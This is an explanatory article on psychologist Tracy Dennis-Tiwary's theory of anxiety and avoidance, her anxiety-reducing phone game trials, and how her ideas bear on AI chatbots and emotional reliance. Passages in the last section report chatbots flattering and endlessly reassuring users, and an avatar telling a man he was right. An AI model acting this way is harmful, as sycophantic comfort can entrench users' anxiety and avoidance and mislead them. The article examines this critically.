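# Tracy Dennis-Tiwary on AI chatbots, emotional reliance and mental health

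## Her theory of anxiety and avoidance, up to 2022

Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is an American clinical psychologist and neuroscientist. She is a professor at Hunter College, part of the City University of New York, where she directs the Emotion Regulation Lab. Emotion regulation is how people change which emotions they have, how strongly they feel them and for how long. Her Hunter College faculty page lists teen anxiety, mental health interventions and the effects of digital technology among her current projects. She earned her doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2001 and later co-founded a company that makes phone games meant to reduce anxiety.

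Her best-known book, which is about anxiety, came out in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. It still bears on what happens to people who can get comfort from a machine whenever they feel bad, a question that chatbots have made pressing. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, as ChatGPT does. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. Emotional reliance means habitually turning to a chatbot for comfort, reassurance or company, to the point where other ways of coping may weaken.

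### What anxiety is for

Dennis-Tiwary's book *Future Tense: Why Anxiety Is Good for You (Even Though It Feels Bad)* bases its argument on a definition of anxiety as apprehension about an uncertain future, whereas fear is the response to a present danger. In WBUR's *Why some anxiety is good, even though it feels bad* (2023), a public radio interview, she gives the example of a person who feels fear when a snake is about to bite, and anxiety when thinking about a snake that might be in the woods on tomorrow's walk. Fear and anxiety feel much alike in the body, which is one reason people confuse them.

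A lot hangs on the word "uncertain". An uncertain future could go badly, but it could also go well, and she thinks an anxious person believes both. Somebody who was sure of the bad outcome would feel despair and would have little reason to do anything. So anxiety comes with some hope attached, and its function is to make people work for the better outcome. Her own example is her first child, who needed open-heart surgery as an infant. In WHQR's *A new book argues that anxiety is good for you* (2022), she credits anxiety with keeping her focused on finding him the best care, and thinks that without it she might have despaired. (The link to hope is partly true by definition, since she reserves the word "anxiety" for cases where some hope remains.)

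Dennis-Tiwary says anxiety has to feel bad because people would ignore a milder feeling. She often compares it to a smoke alarm. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she points out that people who hear an alarm at least check the batteries or look for the fire, rather than putting in earplugs and moving to a quieter room.

Relief from the discomfort is also rewarding. In her summary of *Future Tense*, Dennis-Tiwary describes someone who has felt vaguely anxious for days and wonders whether the cause is a fight with a husband, a deadline or worsening acid reflux. It turns out to be the reflux. Booking a doctor's appointment reduces the anxiety at once, and successful treatment ends it. Psychologists call it negative reinforcement when people repeat a behaviour because it made something unpleasant stop. "Productive anxiety" is a convenient label for anxiety that leads a person to prepare, seek help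 or act, and Dennis-Tiwary herself uses the word "productive".

### Where a disorder begins

Anxiety ranges from butterflies in the stomach to panic. Dennis-Tiwary considers it a disorder when the anxiety and the person's ways of coping with it persistently interfere with their life, which clinicians call functional impairment. A person can feel strong anxiety every day and still not have a disorder, she told Keltner and Newman of the Greater Good Science Center at Berkeley.

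She illustrates this with a boy called Kabir, who at 15 dreads speaking in class. He worries for days before a presentation, can't sleep and won't eat. Then he starts missing school, gives up parties and swim meets, and drops his few friends. By the end of the year he has panic attacks that he mistakes for heart attacks. Dennis-Tiwary says he was diagnosed because he could no longer go to school, do activities or keep friends, and that the intensity of his worry was not enough for a diagnosis.

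This test is somewhat narrower than the one psychiatrists use. The American diagnostic manual generally requires significant distress *or* impairment, so a person who suffers badly while holding down a job can qualify for a diagnosis. This difference is relevant to the main objection to her book.

### Her case against the disease model

Dennis-Tiwary puts much of the blame on her own profession. In her 2022 Wall Street Journal essay *In Praise of Anxiety*, she accuses mental health professionals of making a "terrible mistake" by convincing people that anxiety is a dangerous affliction to eliminate like a disease. This message also implies that an anxious person has malfunctioned and needs fixing. She grants that the motives were good, because medical language helped win resources for treatment.

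She thinks the disease model adds to suffering. People who believe that anxiety is dangerous become anxious about being anxious, then try to avoid or suppress it, which strengthens it. They also lose what she calls an opportunity, because they can't learn to cope with a feeling they never allow themselves to have. In CIIS's *Tracy Dennis-Tiwary*, a public conversation from June 2022, she adds that believing anxiety is dangerous can get in the way of therapy, because the standard treatments involve engaging with it.

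Her main evidence is that treatments, medications and self-help books have multiplied, yet by her figures over 100 million Americans will have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives, and rates among the young have risen for a decade. This is a fair puzzle, but it's weak support for her view that the disease model of anxiety is to blame. An NZ Herald feature on the book lists the explanations people have offered for a similar rise in Britain since 2008: the financial crash, austerity, Brexit, climate change and social media. Before singling out the disease model, one would want to know whether people who hold it avoid more, and get worse, than people who don't, and a rising national rate doesn't show that.

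### How avoidance keeps anxiety going

Her account of avoidance is the part of her theory most relevant to chatbots. Avoidance means escaping or suppressing a distressing feeling or situation. It brings immediate relief but can keep the anxiety going.

She told The Sunday Post, a Scottish newspaper, that people worry about tomorrow's job interview because it could go terribly and they could get the job of their dreams. Under her theory, a man with an interview on Thursday morning might feel sick by Wednesday evening and keep picturing the moment when somebody asks why he left his last job. He might then write to say that he has a cold, and feel much better within a minute.

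That relief is the problem because it rewards the excuse, so he will make one sooner next time. He has also learned nothing about interviews. The question might never have come up, or he might have stumbled over it and still got the job, or he might have failed and found that he could bear it. When the next invitation comes, he will picture the interview the same way and be a little less confident that he can face it. If he stops applying for jobs, he is getting close to what Dennis-Tiwary would call a disorder.

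Now suppose he treats the sick feeling as a clue and finds that it's mostly about one question. He spends forty minutes working out an honest answer and tries it on a friend. His anxiety drops, though not to zero, and he goes on Thursday. Whatever happens there, he learns something he could not have learned at home.

Both versions bring relief through negative reinforcement, so he can't tell from feeling better whether he has coped or escaped. He has coped if he changed something about Thursday, or at least turned up for it. A friend can help him prepare by listening to his answer and finding the weak spot, but one who tells him every hour that it will be fine may only be helping the feeling go away. Keltner and Newman, paraphrasing Dennis-Tiwary, list reassurance about the future, along with picking up a smartphone, among the ways people rush to get rid of anxiety.

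In the same interview, she describes her son's nerves before a maths test. She helped him notice that one type of question still confused him, he studied a bit more, and he did quite well. In the story she had told at CIIS three months earlier, apparently about the same test, he panicked during the exam and forgot to read a question properly. Afterwards he made up a little chant to remind himself to read the question when he panicked, and he used it in the next test. The CIIS version illustrates her theory better, because he discovered what he needed only by taking the test and getting part of it wrong.

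Therapists had built treatments on this logic long before her book. She points to exposure and response prevention, in which patients face what makes them anxious without using their usual escape. For example, a socially anxious person who has been calling in sick would go to work. This is the best-established part of her account, and it requires only that people can learn to tolerate anxiety, not that anxiety is good for them.

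Dennis-Tiwary advises people to listen to anxiety as information, let go of it when the information is useless or the feeling is too much, and otherwise use it to work on something that matters. Letting go can mean exercise, music, seeing a therapist, talking to a close friend or, in her case, writing poetry. Some of this looks exactly like avoidance from the outside. Her examples suggest the difference is that the person has listened to the anxiety first and comes back to the problem if something can be done about it. That distinction is hard to draw in practice, which makes her claim in the book summary that avoiding and suppressing anxiety "always" makes it worse seem too strong.

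### The evidence that anxiety helps

The study she cites most often is *Changing the Conceptualization of Stress in Social Anxiety Disorder* (Jamieson, Nock and Mendes, 2013). The first of its two experiments compared 33 people with social anxiety disorder with 34 without it. Everyone had three minutes to prepare a five-minute speech about their strengths and weaknesses, gave the speech, then counted backwards from 996 in sevens. Some did this in front of two interviewers who gave negative nonverbal feedback throughout, and the others did it alone. The socially anxious participants reported more anxiety and felt less able to cope, but their physical reactions were no stronger than those of the other participants.

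That left room for interpretation to matter, and in the second experiment the researchers tried to change it. They told some participants, anxious and non-anxious, to think of their arousal as a tool for coping. These people's blood vessels constricted less and their hearts pumped more efficiently, a pattern that researchers associate with feeling up to a challenge. They also showed less threat bias, meaning selective and exaggerated attention to threatening information. (In NAMI's *Hope Starts With Us* (2023), Dennis-Tiwary describes it as a speaker who faces a hundred people and sees only the man at the back who is frowning or asleep.)

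In her retellings, she also reports that the coached speakers performed better, with fewer "ums", and had lower heart rates. The paper's abstract mentions neither result. Lower heart rates would also be surprising given the method, because Jamieson and colleagues wanted to keep arousal up and change how people interpreted it. The better speeches may come from another experiment. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) lists a trial by Beltzer and colleagues in which 82 people gave the same kind of speech, and its table of performance trials includes no speech experiment by Jamieson.

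Bosshard and Gomez pooled 44 results from randomized trials of this sort of coaching and found a small gain in performance of 0.23 of a standard deviation, which means the average coached person did better than roughly 59% of the uncoached. The gain was 0.34 for tasks in public, such as speeches, and 0.20 for written ones. Results varied between trials, and in a few, coaching made people do worse. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a small improvement in how people felt and no significant effect on their bodies. So Dennis-Tiwary is right that a few minutes of explanation can help a little, but the evidence for the bodily changes she emphasizes is much weaker.

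These trials also don't match the title of her book, because they test whether anxious people do better when they think of arousal as useful, not whether anxious people do better than calm ones.

She described to NZ Herald an experiment in which some participants wrote about something in their lives that made them anxious, while others wrote about things that made them happy or angry. The anxious group then persisted longer at a problem-solving task and came up with more and better ideas. She gave no numbers. She also says that moderate anxiety raises dopamine, which helps people pursue goals, and oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. She takes the rise in oxytocin as a sign that anxiety pushes people to look for company.

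She firmly approves of company. She cites a 2006 study from the University of Wisconsin in which people lay in a brain scanner waiting for a possible electric shock while holding a loved one's hand, a stranger's hand or no hand. Holding a loved one's hand calmed brain areas involved in managing distress. She calls this "emotional outsourcing" and thinks humans evolved to do it, so she doesn't automatically regard leaning on someone else as avoidance.

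### Does praising anxiety play down illness?

Dana Chudy, a library assistant in Michigan, told WBUR that she had been worried for as long as she could remember. As a child she pretended to be ill to get out of gym class. Her anxiety drove her to do well at college, and she can see why an outsider might point to the results, but she says the internal struggle was "not worth it". She was diagnosed with obsessive-compulsive disorder as an adult.

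A student who gets good grades out of terror is an awkward case for Dennis-Tiwary. She appears to be functioning, and a book that presents anxiety as an advantage could give her another reason not to seek help. The marketing adds to that risk. On its page for *Future Tense*, Hachette Australia calls the "anxiety-as-disease story" false and doesn't mention disorders in its opening pitch. Dennis-Tiwary herself complained to The Sunday Post about "medicating ourselves into oblivion".

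Dennis-Tiwary said unprompted at CIIS that people who hear her argument often feel she isn't acknowledging their pain. In reply, she first distinguishes anxiety as an emotion from anxiety disorders. The benefits she describes belong mostly to moderate anxiety. She says that disorders are real and often need professional treatment, and that patients shouldn't be blamed for thinking about anxiety the wrong way. She recommends cognitive behavioural therapy and accepts that medication can help. She has also rejected the idea that people should just stop whining and pull themselves up by their bootstraps.

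She has less to say to people who think her advice is easier to follow with money and support. "I don't have an answer," she said at the same event, then argued that it is condescending to expect nothing of people whose lives are hard.

Her best reply to the objection is that if treatment means facing anxiety, people who have learned to see it as bearable should be readier to start treatment, and less inclined to avoid it, than people who have learned to see anxiety as a disease. The reviewer in Learning & the Brain's *Future Tense by Tracy Dennis-Tiwary*, who has managed anxiety for many years, seems to have taken the book in that spirit and found it "incredibly useful". But that reviewer already knew they had a problem, and the worry is about people who may not, like Chudy at twenty. For them, Dennis-Tiwary offers a plausible argument but no data on whether it leads anyone to seek help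 sooner.

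## Her research on phones and anxiety-reducing games, 2014 to 2021

Dennis-Tiwary studied phones both as a treatment and as a source of harm well before she wrote about chatbots. Eight years before *Future Tense* came out, she published a trial of a phone game meant to reduce anxiety. She later studied how babies react when their mothers turn to a phone, and argued in the New York Times that anxious teenagers use phones to escape.

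### How the game works

The game targets threat bias, the habit of focusing on signs of threat, as when a speaker sees only the man frowning at the back. Psychologists usually measure it with a task called the dot probe. *Mobile Attention Bias Modification Training Is a Digital Health Solution* (Charvet, George and colleagues, 2021), which Dennis-Tiwary co-wrote, describes a typical version. A cross appears on a screen for half a second. Then two photographs of the same person, one angry and one neutral, appear one above the other for another half-second. The photographs vanish, and an arrow appears where one of them was. The participant presses a key as fast as possible to show whether the arrow points left or right, and the next trial begins half a second later.

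People should respond faster to an arrow if they were already attending to the spot where it appears. If someone averages 600 milliseconds when the arrow replaces the angry face and 620 when it replaces the neutral one, their threat bias is the difference, 20 milliseconds, which suggests that angry faces drew their attention. A negative score suggests that they looked away from the angry faces.

In the test, the arrow replaces each kind of face equally often. Attention bias modification (ABM) turns the test into training by making the arrow appear where the neutral face was. People don't need to be told to ignore the angry faces, because ignoring them makes their responses faster over hundreds of trials. The training is meant to reduce anxiety by weakening attention to threat, which may help keep people anxious.

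Hundreds of trials with arrows are dull, so Personal Zen replaces the photographs with two cartoon sprites in a field, one angry and one calm. After half a second both burrow into the ground, and a trail of rustling grass appears where the calm one went. The player traces the trail with a finger, about 500 times in a session of 10 to 15 minutes. A reporter for Shots, the health blog of the US public radio network NPR, tried the game in 2014 and found it harder than expected to keep track of the sprites. In the story, which Side Effects Public Media republished, Dennis-Tiwary says that the game tries to "train your attention toward the positive".

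### The early trials

Dennis-Tiwary, then publishing as Tracy Dennis, ran the first trial with Laura O'Toole. About 75 people who had scored high on an anxiety questionnaire played either the real game or a placebo version that didn't steer them towards the calm sprite. They played for 25 or 45 minutes, then gave a short speech on camera. Those who had played the real game seemed less nervous and reported less distress.

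In the Association for Psychological Science's press release *Reducing Anxiety With a Smartphone App*, Dennis-Tiwary says that even the 25-minute dose had "potent effects" on anxiety and stress in the lab. But only the 45-minute dose reduced threat bias. If the game works by reducing threat bias, the people who played for 25 minutes shouldn't have felt better. Soothing music can't be the whole explanation, since the placebo players heard it too. The dot probe may be too crude to detect a small change, or the game may help in some way that has little to do with threat bias. The speech also came right after the game, so the trial doesn't show how anyone felt a week later. According to the press release, it was also unclear whether people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder would benefit.

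Dennis-Tiwary, Denefrio and Gelber (2017) next tested whether the game would help people who played it at home, in the short bursts in which they normally use their phones. They studied 29 pregnant women, because stress in pregnancy is associated with worse health outcomes and many women can't easily get treatment. The women played the real game or a placebo for a month, without knowing which they had. Myruski, Cho and colleagues (2021), in another paper she co-wrote, *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Augments the Effects of Gamified, Mobile Attention*, give the dose as 30 to 40 minutes a week and the main result as lower levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. This result is promising but preliminary, since each group had only about 15 women. While the trial was under way, Dennis-Tiwary said it would also examine whether the app promoted "positive birth outcomes", but lower cortisol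 doesn't show that it did.

In a 2021 study, Charvet and colleagues asked 35 people aged 14 to 23 with multiple sclerosis to play the game at least four times a week for four weeks, and 74% did. Negative feelings fell from 22.9 to 19.6 on a scale from 10 to 50. Anxiety also fell, by the adults' own ratings and by parents' ratings of the under-18s, but the younger group's depression scores didn't change. The study had no control group and ran from June 2020 to February 2021, when the pandemic was changing people's lives from month to month. It therefore shows that young patients will use the game, but provides little evidence about whether the game caused the improvements.

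Before training, the participants in that study had an average threat bias of minus 7.7 milliseconds. As a group, they weren't drawn to angry faces, so it's hard to see how reducing that tendency could explain their improvement.

### Mixed results, and her reply

Other researchers have had trouble getting consistent results from ABM. Mogg, Waters and Bradley (2017), in *Attention Bias Modification (ABM)*, reviewed 34 studies in which anxious people trained over several sessions, and found that the effects on both anxiety and threat bias varied. Fewer studies have tested games. *Gamified Cognitive Bias Modification Interventions for Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2018 review, covered four studies and reported success in two. Both were from Dennis-Tiwary's lab, and in one the benefit appeared only in women. A game built by another team reduced neither biased attention nor bad moods.

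Dennis-Tiwary, Egan and colleagues (2016) open their own study of the game, in 42 anxious adults, by saying that the value of ABM "is debated". In *Heterogeneity of the Anxiety-Related Attention Bias*, a 2019 review she wrote with three colleagues, Dennis-Tiwary argues that findings contradict each other because researchers have treated threat bias as one thing when it is several. Some people may have trouble telling what is threatening from what is safe. Others may know that a face is harmless but have trouble pulling their attention away from it. If a trial gives all of them the same training, it may help some, do nothing for others and show an average effect near zero.

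There is decent evidence that anxious people differ in this way. In *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014) gave 106 anxious people a dot probe with five kinds of threat, including angry faces, attacking dogs and pointed weapons. About a third showed a bias towards threats, a fifth a bias away from them, and another third were drawn to some kinds and avoided others. A game that trains people to look away from angry faces seems to be the wrong treatment for someone who already does so.

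However, some of this variety may be noise. Basanovic (2024), in *Attentional biases to signals of negative information*, notes that the usual measures of these biases appear unreliable, which would mean that a person can get quite different scores on different days. Averages over large groups can still reveal a bias. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* (May 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 170 studies in which anxious people showed a moderate bias towards briefly shown threats, about 0.45 of a standard deviation more than non-anxious people. So threat bias is probably real, but the dot probe may be a poor way to find out who has it.

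That's a problem for the 2019 review, because its explanation depends on sorting people into types. Without a way to do that, researchers could explain away any disappointing trial by saying that people differ. A good test would measure people's attention first, predict who should benefit from which training, and then check the predictions.

### The company and the 2025 trial

In 2019 Dennis-Tiwary co-founded Wise Therapeutics, now called Arcade Therapeutics, to develop games of this kind as treatments. As its co-founder and chief science officer, she has a financial interest in whether ABM works. The company has been involved in the largest trial of her approach so far.

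de Rutte, Myruski and colleagues (2025), in *A randomized clinical trial investigating the clinical impact of a game-based digital therapeutic*, randomly assigned 104 adults with clinically elevated social anxiety to four weeks of an ABM game or a sham version. Dennis-Tiwary is the last author. A company poster on the same trial, Ghosh, Baker and Dennis-Tiwary, in *GAME-Pilot*, gives the dose as about 12 minutes a day, four days a week, or a little over three hours in all. Everyone also continued with their usual care. Symptoms fell by 29.7 points with the real game and 14.6 with the sham, on a scale that runs to 144.

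An extra 15 points would be a very good result for three hours of play. But because the sham players also improved, about half of the drop had nothing to do with training attention away from threat. Usual care, the passage of time or the expectation of getting better could all have contributed. The groups differed significantly only in how much their scores changed, not in the scores themselves at any point, including the end. The people with the real game most likely started out somewhat worse, and people who start out worse tend to improve more anyway, so some of the 15 points may be due to luck in the random assignment.

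The size of the effect also depends on the analysis. In the paper it is 0.67 of a standard deviation. On the poster, which analyzed 90 of the participants, it is 0.47. All three of the poster's authors were company employees who disclosed that they might own shares. None of this makes the result wrong, and the trial had a proper control group and was double-blind. It does make a larger trial, preferably by people with no stake in the company, the obvious next step. (The poster says that the company was planning a larger one.)

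The wider evidence on phone-based ABM is also inconclusive. Banire, Orr and colleagues (2024), in *Smartphone-Delivered Attentional Bias Modification Training for Mental Health*, describe the existing literature as a mixture of significant and insignificant effects. As of 2026, it's reasonable to think that these games help some anxious people somewhat, but why they help is much less certain.

### Mothers' phones and teenagers' phones

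While testing a phone game as a treatment, Dennis-Tiwary also studied harm from phones. Her 2017 study adapted the Still Face procedure, a classic experiment in which a parent plays with a baby, suddenly becomes unresponsive, and then re-engages. Babies usually get upset when the parent stops responding. In her version, the mother interrupted play to use a mobile device, then resumed playing. The infants were 7 to 24 months old.

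Infants showed more distress and explored less while their mothers were on the device. In a Hunter College press release, *Moms and Dads, Put Down Your Mobile Phones!*, Dennis-Tiwary adds that infants whose mothers used devices more in daily life recovered less well when play resumed. She concludes that device use "can have a negative impact" on infants' social and emotional functioning.

The experiment shows that babies dislike it when their mothers stop responding to them. It is less clear whether the phone matters, since the babies might have reacted the same way if their mothers had been reading a magazine or talking to a visitor. Parents on their phones at home also tend to look up, talk and keep a hand on the baby rather than go blank. *Tiny Screens, Big Impact*, a December 2025 paper from Austria, describes an experiment designed with this in mind. Mothers did a crossword on a phone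 while staying in contact with their babies as they normally would, and a separate still-face phase served as a comparison.

The finding about daily use matters more because it may reflect something lasting, but it is a correlation. Mothers who are exhausted or lonely, or whose babies are hard to soothe, might well use their phones more. A few minutes in a lab can't rule out these explanations or show how a child will be doing at five. The headline's advice to put down phones also includes dads, although the study observed only mothers.

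Dennis-Tiwary's July 2018 New York Times essay, *Taking Away the Phones Won’t Solve Our Teenagers’ Problems*, opens with Apple's new tools for limiting screen time and with researchers who blame smartphones for a rise in teenage anxiety and suicide. She argues that the conventional wisdom blaming phones is wrong. In a passage quoted in Hunter College's *Dr. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary Publishes 'Most-Read' Op-Ed in Sunday New York Times*, she sees "a good chance" that anxiety drives teenagers, and everyone else, to escape their fears through screens. She calls phones "the ultimate escape machines". She supports making them less addictive, but would put even more resources into treating the anxiety.

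This is her book's account of avoidance, applied to phones four years earlier. It also suggests that the essay separates cause from symptom too sharply. If escaping from anxiety keeps it going, a teenager who reaches for a phone at every uneasy moment should become more anxious over time. On her own theory, phone use could both result from teenage anxiety and worsen it. She is right that taking the phone away would remove one escape and leave the teenager with the original fear.

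### Does a calming game fit her theory?

Personal Zen runs on one of those escape machines and is meant to make people less anxious. This seems odd coming from someone who thinks people are too quick to get rid of anxiety.

Dennis-Tiwary doesn't seem to have addressed the tension directly, but her theory suggests a reply. Threat bias is *exaggerated* attention to threat, so reducing it would make anxiety a more accurate warning without silencing it. A speaker who can see the attentive faces as well as the frowning one sees the room more accurately. Dennis-Tiwary also accepts that people with anxiety disorders need treatment, and the 2025 trial was for people with clinically elevated symptoms.

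The game rewards people for turning away from an angry face every time, so it doesn't teach them which threats to take seriously. Mogg and colleagues call this kind of training "threat-avoidance", an unexpected approach for Dennis-Tiwary, who criticizes avoidance. Attending to threat may also be useful in treatment. In *An integrative review of attention biases and their contribution to treatment*, Barry, Vervliet and Hermans (2015) found signs that patients whose attention stayed longer on threats before treatment improved more. That would make sense if exposure therapy works by letting people look closely at what they fear and learn that they can bear it. But this finding is about existing differences between patients, and it doesn't show that training attention away from threat would make therapy less effective.

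Some of the young people with multiple sclerosis described the game in ways that fit the worry. One called it a "peaceful distraction, at least temporarily" from whatever was going on, and another looked forward to it on stressful days. That may be a good way for someone with an incurable illness to spend 15 minutes, and Dennis-Tiwary's advice leaves room for letting go of anxiety that gives you no useful information. The game would be less helpful to the man with the job interview on Thursday if he felt calm enough afterwards to stop preparing.

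So what people do after they play matters. If socially anxious players start going to parties and speaking up in meetings, the game is helping them face what they fear, but if they feel better and still stay at home, it is closer to an escape. The symptom scale in the 2025 trial separately measures how much people fear each social situation and how often they avoid it, so the data for a first answer may already exist.

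## What she has said about AI companions and chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Dennis-Tiwary has written a Substack newsletter, *The Future of Sanity*, since about 2023. It had reached 90 issues by late October 2026, according to its entry in Reletter's directory. The entry includes the opening lines of the latest five issues, and two of those openings mention AI.

### Her newsletter in autumn 2026

Dennis-Tiwary opens "The Human Tribe", from about mid-September, by complaining that she often wakes up wishing for one day "without thinking, talking, or reading about AI". She supposes that her readers may feel the same. This shows that she was tired of the subject, but not what she thinks of chatbots.

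"Building Back Human" (20 September) and "Freedom to Make Bad Choices & UNGA Takeaways" (1 October; UNGA is presumably the United Nations General Assembly) both begin by welcoming readers to The Human Frequency, her newer name for the newsletter. Neither greeting mentions AI. She describes the newsletter's theme as "tuning into the human frequency", by which she means things like small pleasures, purpose and messiness.

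In "De-Optimize!", from about 9 October, she recalls starting a successor to *Future Tense*, her book in praise of anxiety, in early 2024. Its working subtitle was "The Rewards of Opting Out of Better, Faster, and More". The opening of "De-Optimize!" doesn't connect the new book to chatbots.

"I Wanna Be Your (AI) Lover", from about 15 October, is the one about AI companions. It begins by quoting the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, who told the podcaster Ezra Klein that people come to the computer "primed by a deep disappointment with the people around them". PC (2026), in *AI love you!*, a blog post complaining about how Klein treated Turkle, dates the episode to 15 October, so Dennis-Tiwary probably wrote within a day or so of hearing it. After the quotation, she says that everyone's main question about AI companions is whether they are "good" or "bad". The quotation marks are hers, and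 may mean that she finds the choice too crude or may just be her way of introducing it.

In these openings she doesn't answer that question or say what makes people rely on chatbots emotionally, whether chatbots help users avoid discomfort, or how companies should design them. The line she quotes from Turkle comes closest to a view on reliance, though quoting it doesn't mean she agrees with it. It resembles Dennis-Tiwary's 2018 argument that anxiety drives teenagers to their phones, because in both the trouble starts before anyone picks up a device.

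Her theory of anxiety has implications for all four questions, but they are inferences, and she might not accept them.

### Asking for reassurance every night

Suppose a woman three weeks into a bookkeeping job lies awake thinking that she entered a refund twice. She asks a chatbot whether she will be fired. It replies that everyone makes mistakes, that nobody loses a job over one refund, and that she is obviously conscientious. She feels better and falls asleep. The next night she worries that an email sounded rude, and she asks the chatbot again.

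If Dennis-Tiwary is right about how avoidance keeps anxiety going, the relief rewards the asking, and the woman will ask a little sooner each time. She still doesn't know about the refund. She also hasn't found out that she could get through a night without knowing. (The chatbot was guessing, too. It has no idea how her employer treats mistakes.)

A reply closer to Dennis-Tiwary's advice would treat the worry as information. It might ask the user what exactly she thinks went wrong and when she could check. She would make a note to look up the refund at nine the next morning. If her real worry is that nobody has told her how she is doing, the chatbot could help her work out how to ask her manager. In the morning she would either find a duplicate entry and correct it or find that there never was one, and either result would teach her something that comfort at midnight could not.

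Planning can become a ritual too. If she asks for a plan on the ninth night, after checking the refund and speaking to her manager, the plan is a longer form of reassurance. By then the most useful reply would be a short one, telling her that she has done what she can and can leave the question open until tomorrow. Therapists do something similar in exposure and response prevention, but their patients have agreed to it and know the reason. From a chatbot, without warning, it could seem cold. Some people who ask for comfort at midnight are in real danger, so a chatbot that withholds it by rule would sometimes make a terrible mistake.

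Soothing isn't always wrong on her theory, either. Her advice allows people to let go of anxiety when it gives them no useful information or becomes too much. If the accounts are on a computer at the office, sleep may be the best option. Her own game, Personal Zen, calms people without having them say what is worrying them. On her theory, soothing would be a problem if it happened every night and took the place of everything else.

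The woman could also call her sister. Dennis-Tiwary approves of leaning on people, but the hand-holding study she cites doesn't show whether a chatbot would have the same effect. The sister might well offer the same empty reassurance at first. But by the fourth night she would probably point out that they had this conversation yesterday, or ask whether something else is wrong.

In NPR's *A tech CEO and a psychologist weigh in on AI chatbots*, from interviews recorded in 2024, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman praises the company's assistant, Copilot, for not judging people who ask something "three times over in five different ways". That patience helps someone learning to use a spreadsheet, but for the bookkeeper it removes one of the things that might have stopped her.

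Dennis-Tiwary wouldn't be the only psychologist to make this connection. In *AI and Anxiety*, a May 2026 podcast episode from soundoff.network, the clinical psychologist Ashleigh Golden discusses everyday AI tools together with reassurance-seeking, emotional avoidance and tolerance of uncertainty.

### What her theory implies for design

A chatbot can't tell a first request for comfort from a ninth unless it keeps a record of earlier conversations. So a design based on her theory would need memory, at least for users who want it, and would respond differently when the same worry came back. It would also ask the next evening what the manager said, which gives the user a reason to have that conversation.

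The harder problem for a company is knowing whether its design works. That night, the bookkeeper would probably rate the soothing reply higher because it made her feel better faster. But if relief can reward escape as easily as coping, the company can't tell from her rating which one happened. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could unintentionally make it very good at helping people avoid things. It would learn more by checking weeks later whether users had sent the email, gone to the party or needed to ask less often.

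Suleyman's example of an AI that would do well on such a measure is one that organizes a community get-together for an elderly neighbour. He also says that technology shapes people in return and that designers should think about the consequences in advance. He and Dennis-Tiwary might therefore agree on quite a lot, although he expects people to have AI friends and partners as well as assistants.

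### Turkle's objections

Turkle has studied people's attachments to machines for decades, from Tamagotchis and Furbies to chatbots. Laine Perfas interviewed her about her new book, *Artificial Intimacy*, for the Harvard Gazette in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026). Turkle calls the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots", because people are built to respond to an "I" and a chatbot doesn't have one. She says that after you have the best conversation of your life with a chatbot, it doesn't care whether you cook pasta or kill yourself.

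The psychologist Paul Bloom agrees that nobody is there but doesn't think that settles the matter. Much of what a chatbot offers doesn't depend on anyone caring about the user. The bookkeeper can check her refund whether or not anyone cares about the result. Turkle's objection is stronger when the comfort comes from feeling loved, because she thinks a user comforted in that way has believed something false.

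She also worries about what chatbots do to people's expectations of each other. She told NPR about a man in a stable marriage whose wife was busy with work and children. He felt that some flame had gone out of his life, and he began texting with an avatar of a young woman. It told him that he was right and that it appreciated him. He felt completely accepted, and free to tell it things he wouldn't tell other people. Turkle calls this "pretend empathy". She thinks real empathy grows out of vulnerability, and that people who get used to the pretend kind will start to define relationships by what machines can provide. In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), she says we begin to judge human interactions "by what the chatbot can deliver".

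Turkle comes closest to Dennis-Tiwary when she says that friction between people can feel like too much stress, "but we need that stress", because it keeps us in real relationships. Dennis-Tiwary thinks something similar about anxiety, which she sees as preparing people for an uncertain future. The man would have faced that kind of uncertainty if he had told his wife that he missed how things used to be, because he couldn't have known how she would take it. The avatar let him feel better without having that conversation.

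But this is one man's story, and it doesn't show what he would have done otherwise. He might have spoken to his wife, but he might also have said nothing for another ten years or had an affair. Turkle has described a believable way for AI companions to do harm. To find out how often it happens, researchers would have to compare people who use them with similar people who don't.

Her third objection is political. She told Laine Perfas that society is cutting funds for therapy, social support and social work while technology makes people lonelier, and that companies then offer chatbot friends and an artificial therapist as the cure. The best reply is that turning down the chatbot doesn't restore those services, and someone who is alone now can't wait for the funding to return. Turkle could answer that a cheap substitute makes the funding less likely to return. Both points may be right, and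 if so, a chatbot could help the person who uses it now but leave people who need help later worse off.

### Bloom's case for weighing costs and benefits

Bloom, who teaches at the University of Toronto, argued in The New Yorker in 2025 that AI companions can be better company than many real people. In the essay, reposted by ISPR as *AI is about to solve loneliness. That’s a problem* (2025), he starts from the harm loneliness does. He cites a 2023 report by Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, which linked loneliness to heart disease, dementia, stroke and early death. Bloom compares the harm of persistent loneliness to that of smoking more than half a pack of cigarettes a day.

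If chatbots could remove that risk, the benefit would be enormous. But feeling less lonely may not be enough, because friends also drive people to hospital and notice when their speech is slurred.

In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Bloom gives his most persuasive example, an 80-year-old with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to this person for hours, however repetitive the conversation became. It's hard to find anything in Dennis-Tiwary's theory that counts against this, because the person isn't using the chatbot to put off something like a job interview.

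Bloom supports chatbots with reservations. He says that people get better by dealing with others who disagree with them and don't want to hear every story, and he fears that flattering chatbots cause "real psychological damage", especially to the young. Turkle shares this worry about lost friction, and the two differ mainly on what should follow from it. Bloom wants to compare harms, as one would with self-driving cars by asking whether they kill people less often than human drivers do. For chatbots, he would ask whether people become depressed, delusional or suicidal more often after talking to one than after talking to a therapist, their mother or their best friend.

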